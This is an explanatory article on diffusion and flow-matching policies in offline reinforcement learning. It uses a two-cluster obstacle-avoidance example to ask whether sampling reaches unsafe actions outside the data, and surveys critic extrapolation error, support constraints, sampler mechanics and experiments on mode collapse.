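# Diffusion and flow policies in reinforcement learning, and whether their sampling reaches unsafe actions outside the data

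## What does it mean for an action to lie outside the data?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take, and the rule that picks its actions is called its policy. In continuous control, such as steering a car or moving the joints of a robot arm, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the system draws its action. A generative policy instead turns random noise into an action with a diffusion or flow-matching model, techniques best known from image generation. Researchers adopted these models because they can represent several distinct good actions, while a bell curve has only one peak.

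A policy may turn some noise samples into actions that are rare or absent in the training data, and the system's estimate of where such actions lead is then little better than a guess. Whether a policy can produce such actions, how often it does so, and whether anything bad results are separate questions, and a proof about one does not settle the others.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

At each step the system is in a state s (for a car, its position, its speed and what lies ahead). It takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The return is the sum of all rewards from that step on, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, or the probability density if actions are continuous. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following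 the policy from then on.

Many algorithms train two networks: a critic, which estimates Q, and an actor, which is the policy itself. Training shifts the actor towards actions for which the critic's estimates are high. If there were only a handful of possible actions, the actor would be unnecessary, because a program could compare the critic's estimates and pick the action with the highest one. That search is intractable when actions are continuous, so the actor replaces it.

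Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), and the system tries nothing out during training. The recorded actions were chosen by the behaviour policy, written β, which may be a human driver, an older controller, or, often, a mixture of several. β has no known formula, so the dataset is the only information about how it acts. The simplest way to use the dataset is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy only to reproduce the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning aims at a policy better than β, which must act differently from β in at least some states. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the system had done something else.

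Take a car with an obstacle straight ahead. The action is a single number, negative for left and positive for right. Half of the recorded drivers went left and half went right, so their actions form two equal clusters, centred on −1 and +1, each a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. Any action between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. In symbols,

$$\beta(a)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(a;-1,\,0.1^2)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(a;+1,\,0.1^2).$$

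How much of this falls in the collision zone? For the right-hand cluster the zone begins 0.5 below the centre, which is five standard deviations, and a normal variable falls that far below its mean with probability Φ(−5), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (The zone's far edge is fifteen standard deviations out and makes no visible difference.) The left-hand cluster is the mirror image, so

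$$P_\beta(-0.5<a<0.5)\approx\tfrac12\Phi(-5)+\tfrac12\Phi(-5)\approx 2.9\times10^{-7},$$

or about 3 in 10 million.

### Why a critic overrates unfamiliar actions

The critic's training looks like ordinary regression with one odd feature. For each recorded transition, training pushes Q(s, a) towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,s').$$

The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but the next action a′ comes from the actor, so the target contains the critic's own estimate for an action that β may never have taken in s′. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistake extrapolation error and traced it to several causes. The dataset may contain nothing near (s′, a′). If the environment is partly random, the dataset may also contain too few transitions to estimate how likely each next state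 is. Even with enough data, training weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the critic can be inaccurate for pairs that β rarely visited but the actor visits often.

The experiments used Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, and an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same data, which only one of them generated. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the dataset held a million transitions from a trained expert. The agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

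Extrapolation errors can go either way, but training the actor to maximise the critic's estimates favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average error is zero, but the largest of the ten is about 1.5 on average, and training moves the actor towards the action with that error. An online learner would then try the action, get a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't try it, so the error goes uncorrected. *SMAC* (2026) describes a loop in which overestimates bias the critic's targets upward, and the inflated values push the policy further towards bad actions.

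The error also travels. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write ζₖ for the critic's total error after k rounds of training and δₖ for the fresh fitting error of round k, and obtain

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

An error in the estimated value of one unfamiliar action in s′ can therefore carry over, slightly discounted, to the estimated value of a familiar action in the previous state. More data of the same kind does not fix this. When Kumar and colleagues trained SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on expert data for a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, the actual returns were negative while the value estimates were large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap.

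A critic's largest errors occur in places that depend on how its network behaves away from the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) concentrates on networks of ReLU units, which tend to continue in a straight line beyond the data, so values that are rising at the edge of the data keep rising past it. The paper describes a test in which critics were trained only on the recorded actions and then searched for the action with the highest estimated value. On a Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible size, and the highest-valued ones averaged 0.95. On three other datasets, the averages were 0.81 to 0.84 for the recorded actions and 0.98 or 0.99 for the highest-valued ones. So even a critic that never bootstraps from the actor's choices can give its highest estimate at the edge of the permitted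 range.

The collision zone in the obstacle example, by contrast, lies between the clusters, inside the convex hull of the data (in one dimension, the interval from the smallest recorded action to the largest). According to the same paper, extrapolation is much harder outside the hull than inside it. This is only modestly reassuring, because a critic fitted to good returns near −1 and +1 has no data point to pull its estimate down at 0. A smooth curve through both clusters may well give the collision about as high a value as the swerves.

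### Which support?

The technical word for where the data lies is support. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So et al., 2026) defines the support of the behaviour policy in a state as the set of actions with β(a|s) > 0, and papers often call an action outside it out-of-distribution, or OOD. The definition is precise, but nobody can observe this set. In practice, "support" can mean either the set itself or one of two stand-ins for it.

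One stand-in for β is the dataset itself. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an empirical behaviour policy as the number of times the dataset pairs action a with state s, divided by the number of times s occurs. This is sensible for a board game, but when actions are continuous, the recorded ones are a finite set of points, and a new draw from β would almost surely miss them all. If "outside the data" meant only "not in the dataset", it would cover nearly every action, including those the original drivers would take tomorrow. A usable definition therefore needs a notion of nearness to the recorded actions, and choosing one is a matter of judgement.

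The other stand-in is a clone, a model trained on the dataset to imitate β. Zhang and colleagues build their method on one, and they write that its support only approximates the support of β. A clone can miss actions that β takes, and it can put density where β has little or none. If a policy is guaranteed to stay inside the clone's support, whether it also stays inside the support of β depends on how accurate the clone is.

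These meanings give different answers in the obstacle example. A normal density never reaches zero, so the support of β is the entire number line, and driving straight at the obstacle is formally in support, with a density of about 8 × 10⁻²². Yet a dataset of ten thousand actions from this state has a 99.7% chance of containing no collisions, and a dataset of a million has a 75% chance. Clones can differ in how they act in the gap.

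A cut-off of zero therefore excludes too few actions. Kumar and colleagues instead use a small threshold ε and let a policy choose an action only if β(a|s) exceeds ε. In the example, the density within the collision zone is highest at the zone's edges, at about 7 × 10⁻⁶, so any larger threshold excludes the whole zone. Setting ε = 0.01 permits only actions within about 0.33 of either centre. This kind of rule is called a support constraint. It restricts which actions a policy may choose, but not the probabilities the policy assigns to them.

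Collecting more data will eventually turn up an action with low density under β, but never one with zero density. Until the low-density action appears, the critic's estimate is based on equally little data in both cases. "Off-support" here covers both actions outside the support of β and actions in low-density regions, where β's density is positive but so small that the dataset holds few examples or none.

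### Unusual actions and unusual states

An action is off-support only relative to a state. Steering at 0 is the most common action on an empty road, but it is unusual when there is an obstacle ahead. States can also be unusual, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* separates the two problems by when they arise. During training, the algorithm evaluates the critic only at states from the dataset, so the harm comes from unusual actions, which enter the targets through a′. Once the policy is running, it can also reach states that β rarely or never visited, where both networks have little or no training data.

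Pure behaviour cloning also has this problem. If a clone makes mistakes at a rate e on the states in its data, the tutorial's bound on the expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²e, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state where the clone keeps making mistakes. If training could also collect correct actions for the states that the clone itself reaches, the bound would grow only as He. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, H²e is 10 and He is 0.1.

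*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses separate detectors for actions and states to sort off-support actions by their likely result. An action counts as beneficial if a learned model predicts that it leads to a familiar state at least as valuable as the one the best in-distribution action would reach, and as detrimental otherwise. The sorting is only as reliable as the prediction, but it seems right to judge off-support actions by their results, since some may improve on the recorded actions, which may themselves be dangerous.

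### One bell curve, two clusters

Whether a clone puts density in the gap depends partly on how training measures the mismatch between clone and data. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi)=\int \beta(a)\,\log\frac{\beta(a)}{\pi(a)}\,da.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. With the data distribution first, KL(β‖π) is the forward KL. It averages over the data's actions, so it grows large when the policy gives little density to actions in the data. Policy density where the data has none adds nothing directly. Swapping the distributions gives the reverse KL, KL(π‖β), which averages over the policy's own actions. It grows large when the policy acts where β has little density and becomes infinite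 if the policy puts probability where β has none, but it increases only slightly if the policy ignores half of the data. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) has a mnemonic for this: the forward KL accounts for the full support, and the reverse KL can restrict it.

Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, because the only part of the integral that depends on π is the average of −log π(a) over the data. For a single Gaussian the minimum has the mean and variance of the data. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives that variance for two equal clusters with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and a common standard deviation σ. In the obstacle example the mean is 0 and

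$$\hat\sigma^2=\sigma^2+\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4}=0.01+1=1.01,$$

so the fitted standard deviation is about 1.005, and

$$P(-0.5<a<0.5)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1.005}\right)-1\approx 0.38.$$

The clone steers into the obstacle 38% of the time, more than a million times as often as the drivers it imitates. Its density is highest at 0, the middle of the obstacle, where it is 0.40, compared with 0.24 at the centres of the two clusters.

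*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) calls a Gaussian fitted to two-peaked data an extreme but not uncommon case, and warns that pulling a new policy towards one cloned this way is likely to make learning substantially worse. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) uses the choice between left and right around an obstacle to explain the field's interest in richer policies. The failure also occurs in planning. *Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2023) shows a vehicle controller that fits a Gaussian by forward KL to two routes around an obstacle, covers both, and can select the trajectory that collides.

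A Gaussian fitted by reverse KL behaves quite differently. It can sit on one mode, a cluster of high-density actions that a low-density region separates from other clusters. In the example the two candidates compare as follows (divergences in natural-log units):

| Single Gaussian | Forward KL(β‖π) | Reverse KL(π‖β) | Share of actions that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.6 | 18 | 38% |
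| Mean +1, variance 0.01 | 99 | 0.69 | about 3 in 10 million |

The tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) calls the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking. Samples from the narrow curve almost never hit the obstacle, but the curve leaves out the left-hand route entirely. Training might have settled on the right-hand route even if it were the worse of the two, because, as *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* points out, gradient descent on the reverse KL can get stuck on an inferior mode. Neither direction of the KL divergence can give each route its own peak, because a single Gaussian has only one.

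## How do diffusion and flow policies turn noise into an action?

A Gaussian policy turns noise into an action by drawing a standard normal sample, multiplying it by the standard deviation and adding the mean, so its actions always follow a Gaussian distribution. Diffusion and flow policies start from the same kind of sample (the source noise, written z) but put it through a far more flexible transformation, which can produce several separate clusters of actions. A diffusion model removes noise in steps, while a flow-matching model moves the sample along a learned velocity.

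### Removing noise in steps

A diffusion model learns from recorded actions that the training program has deliberately spoiled. There are N noise levels. Going from level i−1 to level i shrinks the action by a factor √αᵢ, where αᵢ is a fixed number below 1, and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 − αᵢ. The program need not go through the levels one at a time, as Ho, Jain and Abbeel note in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), because a single formula leads from the recorded action a to any level:

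$$x_i=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \bar\alpha_i=\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_i.$$

At the top level, almost nothing of the action remains. A network ε_θ then receives the spoiled action, the level and the state, and predicts the noise. For Diffusion-QL, their offline algorithm, Wang and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal L_d(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\,i,\;\epsilon,\;(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon,\;s,\;i\big)\big\|^2\Big],$$

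where 𝒟 is the dataset. Apart from the state s among the inputs, this is the loss that Ho and colleagues used for images.

The network usually can't predict the noise exactly. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, ᾱᵢ is 0.25, the recorded action is +1 (a right swerve) and the noise is 0.4. The noisy action is then about 0.85. A left swerve (−1) with noise of about 1.55 would have given the same number. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0.68, the average of the two noise values weighted about three to one in favour of the right swerve.

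To produce an action, the sampler sets x_N = z and works down through the levels:

$$x_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(x_i-\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_i,s,i)\right)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The first term is the mean of the step and the second is fresh noise. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes an equivalent procedure in which the policy predicts the clean action, then draws the next point from the distribution determined by that prediction and the current point.

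Ho and colleagues and Diffusion-QL both set ξ to zero in the last step, so the output is the network's final guess at the clean action. Omitting this noise matters more for a policy than for an image model, because policies use far fewer steps. With five steps and Diffusion-QL's formula for the noise levels, noise in the last step would have a standard deviation of 0.44, more than four times the spread of a cluster in the obstacle example.

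The predicted noise also gives the slope of the density. The score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm, so it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, write the reverse step in terms of the score, and matching their version to the one above gives

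$$\nabla_x\log q_i(x\,|\,s)\;\approx\;-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x,s,i)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}},$$

where qᵢ is the density of recorded actions after noising to level i. At the point 0.85 in the example, the score is −0.68/0.87, or about −0.79. It points back towards the obstacle, because this much noise has merged the two clusters into a single hump centred on 0. In the clean data, the score at the same point is about +15 and points towards the centre of the right-hand cluster. The hump splits in two once ᾱᵢ rises above roughly one half. Early denoising steps therefore pull samples inward, and only the later ones sort them into left and right.

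This loss is not quite maximum likelihood. An exact bound on the log-likelihood weights the noise levels unequally, and Ho and colleagues dropped those weights because doing so improved the images. A standard image-quality score, where lower is better, fell from 13.51 to 3.17, while the likelihood bound became slightly worse. Equal weighting puts relatively less weight on the lowest noise levels, where the sampler determines the exact position of the action. Image scores don't show whether that is a good trade for a policy, where one bad sample in a million may matter.

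### Following a velocity

Flow matching connects noise to action by a straight line. Time t runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the action, the opposite direction to the diffusion levels:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,a .$$

A point on this line moves at the constant velocity a − z. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, train a network v_θ to predict that velocity from the time, the state and the current point:

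$$\mathcal L_{\text{flow}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\,t\sim U[0,1],\;z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\;(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(t,s,x_t)-(a-z)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Each training example pairs a recorded action with an unrelated draw of noise, so lines towards different actions cross, and the network cannot tell them apart at a crossing. The squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average velocity of all the lines through that point. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* that if every point moves at the average velocity, the points have the same distribution at each moment as they would if each kept to its own line. At t = 1, that is the distribution of the data.

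An action is then the end point of a differential equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v_\theta(t,s,x),\qquad x(0)=z,\qquad a=x(1),$$

and Park and colleagues solve it by Euler's method, which takes M short straight steps:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\frac1M\,v_\theta\!\left(\frac mM,\,s,\,x\right),\qquad m=0,1,\dots,M-1 .$$

In the two-cluster example, the ideal velocity can be worked out by hand. Starting from z = 0.5, a sample takes ten Euler steps, passing through 0.45, 0.41, 0.37, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40, 0.53, 0.68 and 0.83 and ending at 0.97. The path is far from straight. At t = 0, the noise carries no information about which way the driver went, so the average velocity points at the mean of all recorded actions, which is 0, and the sample drifts towards the obstacle at first. Around halfway, the cloud of samples splits and this one turns right.

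Diffusion samplers also have a deterministic version. Song and colleagues show that every diffusion process has a matching differential equation whose samples have the same distribution at each noise level. This equation leaves out the fresh noise and halves the weight on the score. Lipman and colleagues recover the usual diffusion paths as special cases of flow matching. In practice, diffusion and flow methods differ mainly in the path between noise and data, and in whether the sampler adds randomness during sampling. The number of steps is also a concern for control. Nahim and colleagues report that diffusion policies often need between 5 and 100 network evaluations per action, while a Gaussian policy needs one.

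### How one state gives several modes

With a deterministic sampler, two draws in the same state can differ only because their source noise z differs. Park and colleagues stress that the flow is a fixed function of state and noise, and that the policy is random only because the noise is random. In a given state, z therefore determines the choice between left and right.

Solutions of the differential equation never cross, so for a one-dimensional action the exact flow keeps samples in order. Noise at a given percentile of the standard normal therefore ends at the same percentile of β. For example, the 75th percentile of the noise is z = 0.67, and the 75th percentile of the drivers' actions is a = 1, the centre of the right-hand cluster, so the flow takes z = 0.67 to a = 1.

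| Source noise z | Action from the exact flow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.11 | swerves right |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | swerves right |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | swerves right |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | swerves right |
| 0.0000001 | 0.48 | collides |
| 0 | 0 | collides |

Negative noise gives the mirror image, so −0.5 becomes −0.97. The flow maps nearly all positive noise to a narrow cluster of actions on the right and nearly all negative noise to one on the left. It stretches a tiny interval of noise around zero across the whole gap between them, so noise values of 0.01 and −0.01 produce actions about 1.5 apart.

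The dividing point depends on the state. If nine out of ten drivers had gone right, the flow would split the noise at −1.28 instead of 0, because a tenth of the standard normal lies below −1.28. On an empty road there would be no split. When an action has several components, the dividing point becomes a surface in the space of noise vectors.

In a diffusion sampler that adds noise at each step, the first draw, z, influences the action but doesn't determine it. The same z can end in either cluster, depending on the noise added while the distribution is separating into two humps. The proportions of left and right actions can still be the same as in a sampler that adds no noise after the first draw.

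### One-step samplers and action chunks

Repeated network evaluations take time and complicate training. For the actor to follow the critic's gradient, the gradient has to pass back through every step of the sampler, which Park and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and often unstable. For these reasons, several methods produce an action in a single evaluation.

Setting M = 1 in Euler's method doesn't work. In the obstacle example, the ideal velocity at t = 0 is −z, so one full step takes every noise sample z to z − z = 0, the middle of the obstacle. The error comes entirely from the step size, since the velocity field is exact.

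Park and colleagues get round this by distillation. They train an ordinary flow μ_θ by behaviour cloning, then train a second network μ_ω to jump directly from the noise to the point where the flow would have ended:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(\omega)=\mathbb E_{\,s\sim\mathcal D,\;z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[\big\|\mu_\omega(s,z)-\mu_\theta(s,z)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The second network is the actor. It learns both to match the slow sampler's action and to raise the critic's estimate, without passing gradients back through the sampler. Because both networks receive the same z, the actor has one target for each noise value and doesn't have to average left and right swerves.

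MeanFlow, which comes from image generation, dispenses with the second network. It learns the average velocity over an interval of time, which is the velocity that a single large step needs. For the interval from t to 1, with the state left out of the notation,

$$u(x_t,t)=\frac{1}{1-t}\int_t^1 v(\tau,x_\tau)\,d\tau ,\qquad a=z+u(z,0).$$

For z = 0.5, the average velocity over the whole journey is 0.97 − 0.5 = +0.47, while the velocity at the start is −0.5. Even the signs differ. Computing the integral for every training example would be as slow as sampling, so MeanFlow differentiates the definition along the path and obtains

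$$u(x_t,t)=v(t,x_t)+(1-t)\,\frac{d}{dt}u(x_t,t).$$

The right-hand side can be computed without an integral. Training replaces v with a − z, computes the derivative with the current network, and treats the result as a fixed target.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning*, found that learning became unstable when they combined this method with a critic. Early in training, u is still inaccurate, so adding it to unbounded Gaussian noise often gives actions outside the permitted range (for example, −1 to 1). The program has to clip these actions, so the critic's targets use a different action from the one the policy produced. They fix this by having the network output the action itself, with small initial weights that keep the first outputs within range. Nguyen (2025), in *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, also learns an average velocity without distillation,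 and reports better scores than multi-step diffusion on D4RL, a standard collection of offline benchmarks. *Aligning Flow Map Policies with Optimal Q-Guidance* (2026) trains a network to jump between any two times and uses the jump from 0 to 1 to act.

The same formulas apply if the output is a chunk, meaning the next several actions as one long vector. For a robot arm with seven joints, a chunk of eight steps has 56 dimensions, and so does the source noise. Nahim and colleagues note that diffusion models can represent distributions over action sequences and entire trajectories as well as over single actions. With chunks, one draw of noise can commit the car to one side for several steps, whereas a policy that draws new noise at each step may begin a left swerve and then steer right. A chunk can also be off-support even if each action in it is common in the data. For example, if the recorded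 drivers always steered left-left or right-right, the data doesn't contain the sequence left-right.

### Can the sampler reach every action?

For an ideal flow with Gaussian noise, yes. Lipman and colleagues describe the flow as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Each action a then has exactly one noise vector z that leads to it, and the policy's density is

$$\pi(a\,|\,s)=p_0(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}\right| ,$$

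where p₀ is the density of the noise. A Gaussian density is never zero. Nor is the determinant, because a smooth inverse can't squash a small volume completely flat. So the product is positive for every action, including driving straight at the obstacle, as long as the velocity is regular enough for the differential equation to have a unique solution in both directions.

If the last step of a diffusion policy adds Gaussian noise, the policy's density is positive over the whole action space. The output is a mean plus Gaussian noise, so the density is an average of Gaussians, each of which is positive everywhere.

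Samplers used in practice may break these assumptions. If the last noise term is set to zero, an ideal diffusion policy outputs an average of recorded actions, which always lies within their convex hull, but that hull still contains the obstacle. Euler's method can map different noise samples to the same action if its steps are too long for the velocity field, and in the example a single full step maps them all to one point. A one-step actor may not be invertible, and clipping moves any action outside the permitted range to its edge. The argument also doesn't cover bounded source noise, which can make some actions unreachable.

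A plain Gaussian policy can also reach every action, as can β in the obstacle example, so generative policies are not unusual in this respect. Knowing that a policy can reach an unsafe action is therefore of little use without the probability of it doing so. An exact sampler reproduces β, so it enters the collision zone as often as the recorded drivers do, about 3 times in 10 million. It collides only when the noise z falls within 0.00000036 of zero. The single Gaussian clone can reach exactly the same actions, but it collides 38% of the time.

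If β had exactly zero density in the gap, an invertible flow could not match it even in principle, because the flow would still put some density there. That amount could be arbitrarily small, so in practice the collision rate depends on the errors that training and coarse steps introduce.

### Computing the density of an action

The density threshold of Kumar and colleagues requires a value for β(a|s), which a clone can estimate. If the clone is a flow, the change-of-variables formula above gives the estimate. In the obstacle example, the action a = 1 comes from a noise value of 0.67, where the standard normal density is 0.318. The exact flow shrinks a short interval of noise around that point to 0.159 of its length, so the density of the action is 0.318/0.159, or about 2.0, which agrees with β.

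With more dimensions, the determinant of the whole map is expensive, and Lipman and colleagues use an equivalent formula that accumulates the change along the path:

$$\log\pi(a\,|\,s)=\log p_0(z)-\int_0^1 \operatorname{div}v_\theta(t,s,x_t)\,dt .$$

The divergence, div v, measures how fast the flow spreads nearby points apart, which lowers the density. To compute the density of a recorded action a, the program runs the differential equation backwards from a to z, adding up the divergence along the way. Computing the divergence exactly requires a derivative for each action dimension. A faster method probes the network with random vectors instead. It gives an unbiased estimate of log π(a|s), but the exponential of that estimate is a biased estimate of the density.

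For a diffusion sampler that adds noise at each step, the difficulty is that no single noise vector belongs to an action. Many different chains of intermediate points can end at the same place. The density of any one chain is easy to write down, since each noisy step is a Gaussian, but the density of the action is an integral over all of them:

$$\pi(a\,|\,s)=\int p(a,x_1,\dots,x_N\,|\,s)\;dx_1\cdots dx_N .$$

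This integral has no closed form, and Ho and colleagues only bound its logarithm. Song and colleagues avoid the integral by switching to the deterministic version of the sampler, where the divergence formula applies. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that when the learned score is imperfect, the ordinary score-matching loss does not guarantee a bound on the KL divergence from the data to the deterministic sampler's distribution. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the computed densities are close to those of β.

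Even a deterministic sampler can be hard to run backwards. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *GenPO* that exactly undoing a step of DDIM, a common deterministic diffusion sampler, requires the network's output at the point being recovered. The usual inversion uses the output at the neighbouring point instead, and the resulting errors break the exact correspondence between noise and action. GenPO restores this correspondence by keeping two copies of the action and updating them in turn. Each update depends only on the copy that stays fixed, so the program can undo it exactly. The executed action is the average of the two copies, but the exact density is for the pair. Many pairs have the same average, so computing the density of the executed action would again require an integral.

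## Do trained policies reproduce every mode in their data?

Early work on diffusion policies for robots, including Cheng Chi and colleagues' *Diffusion Policy* (2023), credited the policies' success to their ability to capture several modes. These policies were trained by imitation, with no critic. Later experiments cast doubt on both assumptions behind this explanation, that trained policies have several modes and that this is why they perform well.

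### Generative policies against regression

A regression policy outputs one action per state and learns by minimising the squared error. If half the demonstrations swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, it outputs the average, 0, and hits the obstacle every time. If robot demonstrations contained many such splits, generative policies should outperform regression policies by a wide margin. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of policy on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both but giving the regression version zeros in place of the noise and the time. The generative policies were more than 5% ahead on only a handful of tasks, all of which need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, where a robot arm has to make a tight insertion. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target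 and can go round either side, although researchers often cite it as a multimodal task.

Pan and colleagues then looked for multiple modes by drawing many actions from the flow policy in states where several choices seemed open. The samples in each state formed a single cluster. Even when the block was placed so that left and right were equally good, every sampled trajectory went to the same side.

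Averaging a policy's samples is another way to check whether it reproduces several modes. If a driving policy swerved left around an obstacle half the time and right half the time, a car that executed the average of 64 samples would hit the obstacle almost every time. On the benchmarks, averaging 64 samples lowered success only slightly, from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang.

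A third experiment removed the choice between modes from the data. Pan and colleagues made a trained flow policy deterministic by starting it from z = 0 every time, then used its successful runs as a new training set. Flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and regression policies 58% when trained on the original human demonstrations, compared with 72% and 64% on the new data. Pan and colleagues conclude that multiple modes can't explain the whole gap, which seems right because 8 points remain without them. But the gap was 20 points with the human data, so variation in that data, including multiple modes, may explain more than half of it. The comparison also depends on the network. In a further test on Tool-Hang with smaller networks, regression did at least as well as flow on the deterministic data with one architecture and clearly worse with two others.

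Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to how a generative policy computes its action. To isolate this, they built MIP, a policy that predicts the action twice. The first prediction uses only the state. The second also takes an action as input. During training, that input is 0.9 times the recorded action plus 0.1 times random noise, and the network learns to predict the recorded action. At run time, the input is 0.9 times the first prediction, with no noise. MIP gives one action per state, so it can't have several modes, yet it roughly matched the flow policies. On Tool-Hang, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 54% for versions with only the noise or only the second step.

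The benefit seems to come in states slightly off the recorded paths. Pan and colleagues perturbed the demonstrations and measured how far each predicted action lay from the span of the demonstrators' actions in the most similar recorded states. Flow and MIP stayed closer to that span than regression did, although all three had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. They call this manifold adherence and leave its cause as an open question. If this finding holds up, a cloned policy that samples in several steps can be less likely to leave the data than one trained by plain regression. In the paper's Push-T illustration, a flow with more steps goes round the block, while one with fewer steps runs straight into it.

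Pan and colleagues blame sparse data when a flow policy learns only one side of a two-sided choice. A robot's observations have so many dimensions that two demonstrators rarely make different choices in nearly the same state. The network can therefore fit every example by mapping one state to left and a neighbouring state to right. A map that changes this quickly has a large Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs. So even a deterministic policy's behaviour can look diverse. For example, the kitchen demonstrators did their tasks in different orders, and regression policies reproduced about as many of those orders as flow policies did.

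One might expect a many-step sampler to be better at such rapid switching. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this when the actions in each state form a single hump. Write μ(s, z) for the exact flow's action, L for the largest factor by which the velocity responds to a change in state, and κ for the sharpness of the hump (for a Gaussian, one over the variance). Then

$$\|\nabla_s\,\mu(s,z)\|\;\le\;L\sqrt{1+\tfrac1\kappa}.$$

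With a variance of 1, the extra factor is about 1.4, and it shrinks to 1 as the variance goes to zero, however many steps the sampler takes. In measurements on Push-T, flow policies were less sensitive to the state than regression policies, with average constants of 0.45 for flow and 0.90 for regression.

### Balanced data, one surviving mode

If sparse data were the only reason policies miss modes, a policy should reproduce both choices in a state where the data contain many examples of each. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a version of Push-T in which the block starts 180° from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They mirrored the demonstrations so that every training batch contained both directions equally often. They trained ten standard diffusion policies with different random seeds and ran each 50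 times from the same starting state.

Eight of the ten policies each turned the block the same way in all 50 of their rollouts. The other two turned it in their less-used direction 12 times in total, or 2.40% of the 500 rollouts across all ten policies. The favoured direction varied with the seed, so neither the data nor the geometry of the task explains the preference.

The loss of a mode comes from training, not from the diffusion formula. For a finite set of recorded actions, a program can compute the ideal denoiser exactly, with no training. Zhang and colleagues computed it for the starting state and ran it through the same sampler, with the same number of steps, as the trained networks. It produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise samples, its outputs matched 174 different recorded action chunks, while the trained networks' outputs matched 2.6 on average.

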